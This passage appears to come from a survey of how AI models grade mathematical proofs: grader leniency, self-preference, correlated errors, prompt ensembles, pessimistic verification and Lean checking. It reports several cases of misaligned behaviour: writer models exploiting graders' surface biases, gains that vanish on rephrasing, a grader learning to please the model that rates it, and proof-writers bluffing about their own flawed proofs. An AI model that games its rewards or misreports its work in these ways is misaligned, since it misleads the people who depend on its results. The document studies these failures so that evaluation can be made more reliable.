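Some proposed causes describe how graders behave without explaining it. *QEDBench*, for example, links its graders' leniency to "agreeableness bias", a term from a 2025 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that model graders recognised over 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of incorrect ones.

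### Formatting and style

Graders may also reward proofs for looking rigorous. *QEDBench* tests this by correlating each grader's scores with how densely the proofs use LaTeX, the markup language mathematicians use to write formulas. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.036, which is not clearly different from zero.

*QEDBench* calls the effect "proof-by-intimidation", but the correlations are weak. Density is associated with only 2.9% of the variation in Qwen's scores and 2.5% in Llama's (the squared correlations), so formatting can explain very little of Llama's leniency.

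Even the small effect may not be due to formatting. The calculation compares density with the score, rather than with the amount by which the score exceeded the experts' mark. If better proofs contained more formulas, an accurate grader's scores would also correlate positively with density. GPT-5.2 Pro's result is some evidence against this explanation, because its scores agreed best with the experts' and showed no such correlation. Giving graders the same proof in two formats would test the effect of formatting directly.

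Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues, who tested the simple text classifier on the Open Proof Corpus, found another sign that style matters. They trained Qwen3-30B as a grader with reinforcement learning on that corpus, then tested it on competition proofs with human verdicts and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of those solutions had the right answer and the rest had a wrong one.

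Training raised the share of accepted proofs that were valid from 23% to 54%. On the numerical problems, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The researchers suggest that the model learned to recognise bad proof style, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated, but did not get better at judging the mathematics.

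This explanation is a hypothesis, although the paper's abstract states it more firmly. The figures show that the trained grader was much stricter on the numerical problems. It accepted 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%, and about 10% of those with wrong answers, down from about 44%. A grader that had learned to demand full justification would behave this way, because solutions to such problems often skip it. Some of the rejected solutions may also have reached the right answer by bad reasoning, in which case the grader was right to reject them.

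Experiments outside proof grading show larger effects of form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that supply training rewards. In one study, researchers replaced answers with single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of these empty responses and GPT-4o approved 14.6%. In another, researchers trained a model to earn high scores from a process reward model, and 43% of the gain disappeared when they rephrased the responses. The second experiment is closer to the test that *QEDBench* lacks, because rephrasing changes the wording but should preserve the argument.

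So surface form can change a grader's verdict, particularly with older models and when training rewards a writer for exploiting it. But there is little evidence that surface form explains many of the false acceptances by the strongest proof graders.

### Whether a grader must be able to solve the problem

A more obvious explanation is that graders lack ability. *QEDBench* cites *No Free Labels*, a 2025 paper by Krumdick and colleagues, for the claim that a model judge fails on problems it could not solve itself. Pandit and colleagues suspected something similar when they ranked graders on *Hard2Verify*.

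To compare the two skills, Kong and colleagues had eleven model configurations write proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems and grade 91 proofs of the same problems. The table shows six of the configurations. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the configurations ranked in the same order on both skills, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

| Model | Proof-writing score | Valid-pass rate | Score on flawed proofs when reasons count | Balanced F1 |
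|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 62.1 | 53.3% | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5% | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5% | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 99.5% | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5% | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9% | 32.5 | 48.5 |
| *Rank correlation with proof writing, all eleven* | | −0.492 | 0.784 | 0.214 |

Models that wrote better proofs were clearly better at catching flaws, but they also tended to reject more valid proofs. These effects largely cancelled out in the balanced F1, so skill at writing proofs is a poor predictor of overall grading performance. GLM-5.2 had the best balanced F1, although it was much worse than GPT-5.5 at writing proofs.

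These correlations are imprecise because they come from only eleven configurations, two of which are settings of the same model. Where the estimate is 0.214, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The 0.784 is more reliable, but it may partly reflect strictness, since a rejection earned at least half credit even when its reasons were poor.

These figures also don't test the claim, which *QEDBench* attributes to Krumdick and colleagues, that the same grader does worse on problems it can't solve than on those it can. Kong and colleagues compare different models, and a generally better model would score higher on both writing and grading even if it failed at each on different problems.

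The claim is wrong in its strict form, because a model can find flaws in proofs of problems it usually can't solve. gpt-oss-120b scored under 6 for writing proofs of these problems but earned about a third of the available credit for grading flawed proofs of them. Most of that credit must have come from problems it usually couldn't solve. A reader can spot a false calculation or a missing case without knowing how to finish the proof.

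Gupta and Joshi describe a study of one kind of grader, which had no reference solution. Errors by stronger models were harder for it to detect. It caught only 17% of wrong solutions by strong models, compared with 68% of those by weak ones. Harder problems also led it to reject more correct solutions, 49% for the hardest quarter of problems compared with 0.6% for the easiest.

Inability to solve the problem does not seem to be the main reason graders accept flawed proofs, since supplying the solution can help very little. When Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-30B a marking scheme, the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose from 60% to 92% on the numerical problems, but the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose only from 23% to 24%. A grader that knows the answer can easily reject a wrong one, but a grader given a correct proof still has to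 find the fault in a different proof. Larger models have sometimes gained more from marking schemes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in *RefGrader*, so this result may not apply to them.

Kong and colleagues report the opposite problem in GPT-5.5, which overlooked errors in other models' proofs that it seldom made itself. Their counts support this well for structural errors, such as unfinished arguments, which accounted for only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs but 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted. The evidence is weaker for reasoning errors, which accounted for 26 of its own failures and 74 of the flawed proofs it accepted.

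The comparison shows that a model that usually finishes its own arguments can miss another model's unfinished argument. BIG-Bench Mistake separated finding errors from correcting them, and avoiding errors seems to be a third skill that only partly overlaps with those two. The comparison doesn't show how many structural errors GPT-5.5 caught, however. If the proofs it graded contained hundreds of them, missing 25 would be a good result.

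### Models grading their own proofs

*QED* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write and check proofs for open research problems. At first, its developers had one model do both jobs. They believed that doing both in the same session predisposed the model to accept its own argument. When they put the two jobs in separate calls, the checker still often missed subtle flaws, and they later made the checking stage more independent. The paper does not report how often a different model would have missed the same flaws.

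Formal tests of self-preference give results that seem to conflict. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own valid steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the flawed steps in its own solutions than in those by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. These results are consistent with self-preference, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's flawed steps, which suggests that those errors were hard for any grader to detect. All three models caught Claude's errors most often.

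Dekoninck and colleagues' published totals for the 2026 USAMO show that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave more marks than the human review did, both to their own proofs and to the other's. Dekoninck and colleagues list self-preference among the known biases of model graders, but it may not fully explain these results. The amounts are hard to compare directly because a grader has more room to inflate weak proofs than strong ones, so the last column gives the extra marks as a share of the marks that the human review withheld.

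| Grader | Author of the proofs | Extra marks (of 168) | Share of withheld marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 23% |

By this measure, Claude graded both sets of proofs alike. Gemini inflated the scores of its own proofs somewhat more, but most of its inflation applied to both sets. The totals come from four attempts at six problems, so a difference of a few marks could easily be due to chance.

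*QEDBench* makes a similar adjustment with many more proofs. It fits a statistical model that predicts each grader's score from the experts' score and the grader's usual strictness, and estimates how much higher each grader scores proofs from its own model family. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was +0.033 for Gemini, −0.002 for Claude, −0.009 for GPT and −0.014 for DeepSeek. For comparison, Llama 4 Maverick's average inflation in combinatorics was 0.36.

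Gemini was the only family with a positive effect, and the only one in which the same model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, both wrote and graded proofs. In the other families, different models wrote and graded, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer and Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader. A model may therefore slightly favor its own text without favoring text from its family. The three tests used different versions of Gemini, and in all three it graded its own work slightly more leniently, but the effect is too small to explain why graders accept so many flawed proofs.

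General leniency reconciles these findings. A lenient grader inflates the marks of all proofs, including its own, so it overrates itself compared with human graders but may show almost no favouritism compared with how it marks other models' proofs. Older graders may have shown more favouritism, since o4-mini clearly favoured OpenAI's models on the 2025 USAMO.

### Shared errors and effective votes

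Different models can make the same mistakes even if none favours its own family. The statistical model in *QEDBench* gives each proof its own adjustment, so if all seven graders overrate a persuasive proof, the calculation attributes this to the proof and the shared error doesn't show up as favouritism.

Shared errors matter because panels of graders depend on one member catching what another misses. Gupta and Joshi's survey mentions in passing a figure from another study, that nine frontier model judges count for only about two independent votes. It covers model judges in general, so it may not hold for those grading proofs.

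Suppose that n graders have the same error rate and that the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. This is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the graders always err together. A common definition of the number of effective votes is

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent graders whose average verdict would vary as much as the panel's. For nine graders to have two effective votes, the correlation ρ must be about 0.44. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would have only about 2.3 effective votes (1 ÷ 0.44).

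The table shows how often the panel of nine graders would accept a flawed proof under three assumptions, if each grader accepts 30% of flawed proofs. In the second row, the graders give the same verdict on 44% of flawed proofs, as if they were one grader, and judge the rest independently. In the third row, each proof has its own chance of fooling a grader, ranging from almost 0 to almost 1. In both rows, the correlation between any two graders' verdicts is 0.44.

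| How the errors are related | A majority accepts | All nine accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.002% |
| Identical verdicts on some proofs | 19% | 13% |
| Some proofs more persuasive than others | 27% | 5% |

If the errors were independent, a panel that required all nine graders to accept would pass about one flawed proof in 50,000. With correlated errors, it passes between one in 20 and one in eight. In the third case, a majority vote is hardly better than a single grader. The two correlated cases also differ a great deal, so the number of effective votes is not enough to predict how a panel will perform.

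To show whether graders make the same mistakes, a test must measure the correlation between their errors rather than their verdicts. Two excellent graders will usually agree because they are usually right, even if they miss different flaws. A useful test would therefore compare graders on flawed proofs alone, and separately on valid ones.

The evidence that graders make the same mistakes on proofs is indirect. Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of different graders to choose the best of eight proofs for each of 60 problems. Averaging generally did no better than the best single grader. Shared errors would produce this result, but so would mixing a good grader with weaker ones. The exception was a combination that included a grader trained on similar proofs, and the researchers attributed its better result to the training material.

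Repeated runs of one model probably share more errors than different models do. GPT-5, for example, repeatedly accepted the same wrong USAMO proofs. Naik and colleagues found that running a single prompt twelve times was less accurate than running a varied set of prompts. The single prompt's verdicts also changed more often when they repeated the test, which they attribute to highly correlated votes.

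A model's verdicts can change considerably with its instructions. Two of Naik and colleagues' error-finding prompts, one for strict grading and one that looks for false lemmas, led to different verdicts on 51% of the problems. Much of that difference may come from one prompt being stricter than the other, and a difference in strictness would not help a panel find errors that the stricter prompt misses. But some variety is useful even within one model. Wang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b three times, and the runs caught different errors.

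## Changes to the grading procedure and their measured effects

Almost any prompt that invites objections will make a grader catch more flaws, but it is harder to do this without also rejecting many more valid proofs. Researchers have tried extra information, different prompts, repeated readings, special training and stricter proof formats, but not all of them have measured both the flaws caught and the valid proofs rejected.

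### Reference solutions and marking schemes

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues compared the effects of giving a grader a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. They built ProofBench, a set of 435 solutions to 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1 wrote the solutions, and five experts marked them out of 7. Several later grader tests use this ProofBench, which is different from Google DeepMind's IMO-ProofBench.

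Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. Six models then marked the solutions. The table shows how far their marks were from the experts' on average, with the average over-marking in brackets.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
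| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

The marking scheme accounted for most of the improvement, as in *RefGrader*. Adding the reference solution to the scheme made every model give higher marks, but only o3 became more accurate.

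The two documents helped o3 tell good proofs from bad ones, rather than only making it stricter. Without them, it gave the worst solutions (worth 0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too many on average, and it gave the best solutions (worth 5 to 7) about 0.8 points less than it did with the documents.

These figures concern marks, and Ma and colleagues do not report how many flawed proofs each grader would have passed as complete. The graders also used the same marking schemes as the experts. When the researchers gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its accuracy fell, so some of the gain came from knowing how these experts had divided the points. In a manual check of large disagreements, o3 had sometimes given too many marks to solutions that followed the scheme's structure but relied on false claims. MABGrader is meant to counter this over-marking by making the model argue for low marks.

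The final design, ProofGrader, uses o3 with both documents and takes the median of five marks. Repeating the grading reduced the average error only from 0.98 to 0.93. Having the model give a verdict and list the errors before choosing a mark made o4-mini more accurate but o3 less accurate.

ProofGrader was much more useful for choosing among proofs than a version of o3 that only judged them correct or incorrect. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked them all. The proofs that ProofGrader rated highest earned 4.14 points on average, compared with 2.48 for those the other grader chose. Always choosing the best proof would have earned 4.62. Some of the difference arises because a grader that only gives verdicts cannot rank the proofs it accepts, so the result does not show which grader's verdicts are more reliable.

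### Twelve prompts and a vote

Naik and colleagues measured six models' verdicts on olympiad-level proofs, using three ordinary grading prompts. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. With one of the prompts, GIMO, which requires a strict step-by-step check, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many valid ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by about 27 points.

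Together, the twelve error-finding prompts from the same study found the errors in all but three of 140 flawed proofs (all but five, according to the paper's introduction), but they had a similar drawback, since the harshest prompt rejected 37.3% of valid proofs. A grader that required a proof to pass all twelve would reject at least that share of valid proofs.

The prompts differ greatly in strictness. Extreme Skeptic tells the model to assume that a proof is incorrect unless every step is convincing. False Lemma Verifier tells it to look only for counterexamples to the proof's stated lemmas, so this prompt rarely leads to the rejection of a valid proof but misses many flawed ones.

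To get a usable grader, Naik and colleagues had their coding agent search again, this time for the combination of prompts with the best balanced accuracy. The resulting ensemble makes twelve calls to the model:

- Five calls use the same general prompt for grading olympiad proofs.
- Seven calls use a different specialised prompt each. One checks the conditions of every theorem, for example, and another compares what the proof establishes with what the problem asks.

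The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. If all five general calls reject a proof, the ensemble rejects it even if the other seven accept it. Several of the specialised prompts include an instruction to overlook small gaps that a reader could easily fill, which probably helps to keep valid proofs from being rejected.

The ensemble raised the open models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points. On IMO-GradingBench, it led them to accept fewer flawed proofs and also reject fewer valid ones, so it did more than make them stricter. With the ensemble, gpt-oss-120b accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of valid ones. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, without the ensemble, accepted 5% of flawed proofs but rejected more valid ones than gpt-oss-120b did.

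The figures for the ensemble may be slightly too favourable, because the agent tuned the prompts on 200 of the benchmark's 1,000 proofs. But the ensemble also helped on ProofBench, where Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%. Merging the prompts into one long prompt and running it once worked about as well as an ordinary prompt. The benefit therefore seems to depend on separate readings, which make grading about twelve times as expensive.

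### Rejecting a proof after any objection

The ensemble can accept a proof despite four objections. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, propose a stricter rule, which rejects a proof if any reading finds an error. They argue that models often overlook real errors but seldom invent convincing ones, so one objection should outweigh several approvals. They tried three versions:

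- **Simple:** the model reads the whole proof several times.
- **Vertical:** the model examines one short part of the proof at a time.
- **Progressive:** the model reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. Three rounds need at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

On IMO-GradingBench, the progressive version raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5 mini caught from about 66% (calculated from the published balanced F1) to 81.6%, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%. Some of the gain may come from reading the parts closely rather than from the stricter rule.

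A majority vote over repeated readings made almost no difference. With majority voting, GPT-5 still accepted 7 of 48 flawed USAMO proofs.

Huang and colleagues think that fewer valid proofs are rejected than it appears, because some of the proofs labelled valid are flawed. They reviewed 20 of GPT-5's apparent false rejections. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the original annotators had missed. In another nine it had found a minor error, and in two its objection was baseless. For the weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless.

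The researchers looked for wrong labels only where their method had apparently rejected a valid proof, so corrections could only improve its score. The finding may also not apply to other proofs. In VerifierBench, Kong and colleagues attributed almost all of GPT-5.5's false rejections to excessive strictness.

The method also helped a model improve its own proofs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO when it answered directly. It scored 17 when it revised its proofs after up to twelve ordinary readings, and 22 with the progressive version, which used about a quarter less computation than the ordinary readings. People graded the proofs, but each method produced only one set of six, and the score on one problem fell from 6 to 4.

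### Why eight readings still miss flaws

Kong and colleagues use the same rule in the automatic grader that scores proofs for *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained this grader from Intern-S2-Preview-35B. It reads each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if the grader accepts it every time. On 94 proofs held out from training, the rule raised the flaw-catch rate from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the valid-pass rate from 81.4% to 79.4%.

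The figures before the change appear to describe a single reading. The study normally averages scores over four separate responses, and the earlier rates of 77.0% and 81.4% fit some such average, since neither corresponds to a whole number of proofs out of 60 or 34. The final rates correspond to 51 of 60 flawed proofs and 27 of 34 valid ones.

A single reading therefore misses 23% of flawed proofs. If the eight readings missed flaws independently, the chance that all of them would miss the same one would be

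0.23⁸ ≈ 0.000008

or about one flawed proof in 130,000. In fact, nine of the 60 flawed proofs passed, or 15%. With so few proofs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%, but independent errors cannot explain it.

The valid proofs show the same pattern. If each reading independently accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, only 0.814⁸, or about 19%, would pass all eight, but 79.4% did. The grader usually gives the same verdict each time, whether it is right or wrong, so extra readings mainly affect proofs on which its verdict varies. This correlation makes the rule much less effective at catching flaws, but it also keeps the rule from rejecting most of the valid proofs.

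Different models might share fewer errors. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that attempted an open problem about error-correcting codes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had to approve a proposed solution. In three of twelve checks, Gemini approved a solution that GPT-5.4 rejected, so a system with Gemini as its only grader would have declared the problem solved three times. No expert judged those three proofs. The researchers also did not test repeated grading by one model, so they cannot tell how much of the benefit came from using different models.

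The requirement for unanimous approval also hid a technical fault. In ten of the twelve checks, the Claude grader produced an error or a response the program could not read, and the program recorded each one as a rejection. Even a perfect proof would have failed, but the results looked like ordinary unanimous rejections. Xu and colleagues suggest recording a failed reading separately and alerting the operator.

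Requiring two graders to accept a proof can remove false acceptances but cannot correct false rejections. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), one model screens candidate formal proofs and a second examines those that pass, so the second never examines valid proofs that the first rejected.

### Training graders to give the right reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* also compares methods of training its grader. Kong and colleagues first rewarded the model only for the right verdict. They then tried a reward that also depended on how well the model's reasons matched the experts' notes, scored on the same scale as in VerifierBench. Each later row of the table adds a further change.

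| Version of the grader | Valid-pass rate | Flaw-catch rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the right reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More proofs labelled by experts | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| More valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| All eight readings must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

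Rewarding graders for giving the right reasons raised the share of flawed proofs they caught by 4.8 points without lowering the share of valid proofs they passed. The gain amounts to about three proofs out of 60, so it could be due to chance.

The mix of training examples had a larger effect. Most of the extra proofs that experts labelled were flawed, and training on them made the grader reject many more valid proofs. To correct this, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples. This raised the valid-pass rate by almost 25 points and lowered the flaw-catch rate by less than three. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the repairs instead of experts, so some of the added proofs may still have been flawed.

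GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs in the same test and caught 80.0% of the flawed ones. The trained grader caught slightly fewer flawed proofs in a single reading but accepted far more valid ones, probably in part because it had learned which omissions these experts considered acceptable. It may also have benefited from seeing a reference solution, which it normally does and models tested on VerifierBench do not, or from training on other proofs of the same problems.

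In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues partly based the grader's reward on a second model's check of the errors that the grader listed. The second model's average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grader's scores stayed the same. The grader's reasons seem to have improved, but the second model supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the grader may partly have learned to write reports that this model rated highly.

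As the model's proofs improved, people found it harder to spot the remaining errors. The researchers therefore developed an automatic way to label new proofs for training the grader:

1. The grader analyses each proof many times.
2. The second model checks each analysis that reports an error, and a majority of several checks decides whether the report is sound.
3. If enough sound reports give the proof the same lowest score, that score becomes its label.
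4. If no report of an error proves sound, the proof counts as valid. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures. Such figures matter, as the eight-reading experiment shows, because if the grader misses a flaw every time, the procedure labels the proof valid and trains the next version of the grader to accept similar proofs.

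The researchers also tried to reduce the number of bluffed proofs that reach the grader. When they asked the proof-writing model to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. They changed its reward to

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A model that writes a worthless proof now earns up to 0.24 if it accurately describes the proof's faults, and nothing if it gives the proof full marks. A valid proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

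### Dividing a proof into self-contained parts

In a long proof, the grader has to remember exactly what earlier steps established. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, from May 2026, describes a format that makes this easier. It borrows the structure of formal proofs but keeps ordinary language. The procedure has five steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as separate modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. Modules may use one another's conclusions, but not in a circle.
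2. In an optional step, the model compares the new version with the original and corrects any differences.
3. The model checks each module on its own, assuming that the conclusions it borrows are true.
4. A further call to the model weighs the objections and gives a verdict, using whatever standard of strictness the user has set.
5. The whole procedure runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

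Rewriting a proof can help a grader check it, as one flawed solution to a 2024 IMO problem shows. The solution first proves that a certain set cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. The rewritten proof includes the earlier result as a premise of the lemma, so the grader can compare the result directly with the lemma's use of it.

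The researchers tested the method on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini, using eight runs. It caught about 90% of the flawed steps, about as many as ordinary grading under the same rule, but wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. When they converted the results into verdicts on whole proofs, the method caught more flawed proofs, but its rejections were not consistently more accurate. Grading the rewritten proof in a single call also worked better than ordinary grading, so some of the benefit came from the rewriting alone.

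In a single run on proofs from First Proof's second batch, the method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors that referees had reported, compared with 54% for ordinary grading, a difference of about three errors. The share of objections that matched a reported error was about the same for both. Repeating the checks raised the share of reported errors the method found to 71%. Only three of the proofs in this test were valid, too few to measure false rejection. Sun's stepwise procedure, which also rewrites proofs in more detail, caught every invalid proof in its test but failed to confirm some of the valid ones.

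Rewriting does not guarantee correct grading. A language model still judges every module, and the rewritten version may omit an error in the original or introduce a new one.

### Checking proofs with Lean

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, can check a formal proof without relying on a model's judgment. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from Lean's axioms and definitions. If a complete proof passes and adds no axioms of its own, the formal statement is a theorem, unless that core program has a bug.

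The formal statement must still match the intended one. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so "2 − 3 = 0" is true for natural numbers. Someone who overlooks this convention when translating a problem may prove something different. Using Lean to grade an existing proof also requires the formal steps to match the ones the author wrote. Otherwise, Lean may verify a corrected version of a flawed proof.

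In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested a system that checks students' written proofs in an undergraduate linear algebra course. Language models translate each step into a Lean statement and then try to prove it. If they prove every step, they try to combine the steps into a full proof. Finally, a language model turns Lean's response into feedback in ordinary language.

In 23 sessions, students submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 of them correct, 57 wrong in at least one step and 24 incomplete. The system passed very few of the flawed or incomplete proofs, though the researchers give no exact count. It marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and four as incomplete, a false rejection rate of about 27%.

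Many of the false alarms arose because the models could not find a formal proof of a true step, especially when a student used an unusual method. Others arose because students left out details that a human reader would assume, such as the dimensions of a matrix. Failing to prove a step in Lean is therefore only weak evidence that the step is wrong.

The translation also hid some real errors. Experts found that the models had changed the meaning of 22 of the 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of the 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean cannot process a statement like that, so the model corrected the slip despite instructions to preserve mistakes. Graders that read ordinary proofs sometimes repair arguments in the same way.

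One incorrect step was translated accurately but still passed, because the system had classified it as a fact the student was repeating from earlier, and it does not check such facts. Lean worked correctly in all these cases, and the mistakes came from the language models that prepared its input.

These problems are smaller when readers are meant to rely on the formal proof. Readers still need to confirm that the formal definitions and the final statement express the intended theorem, but they do not have to check every step of the argument themselves.
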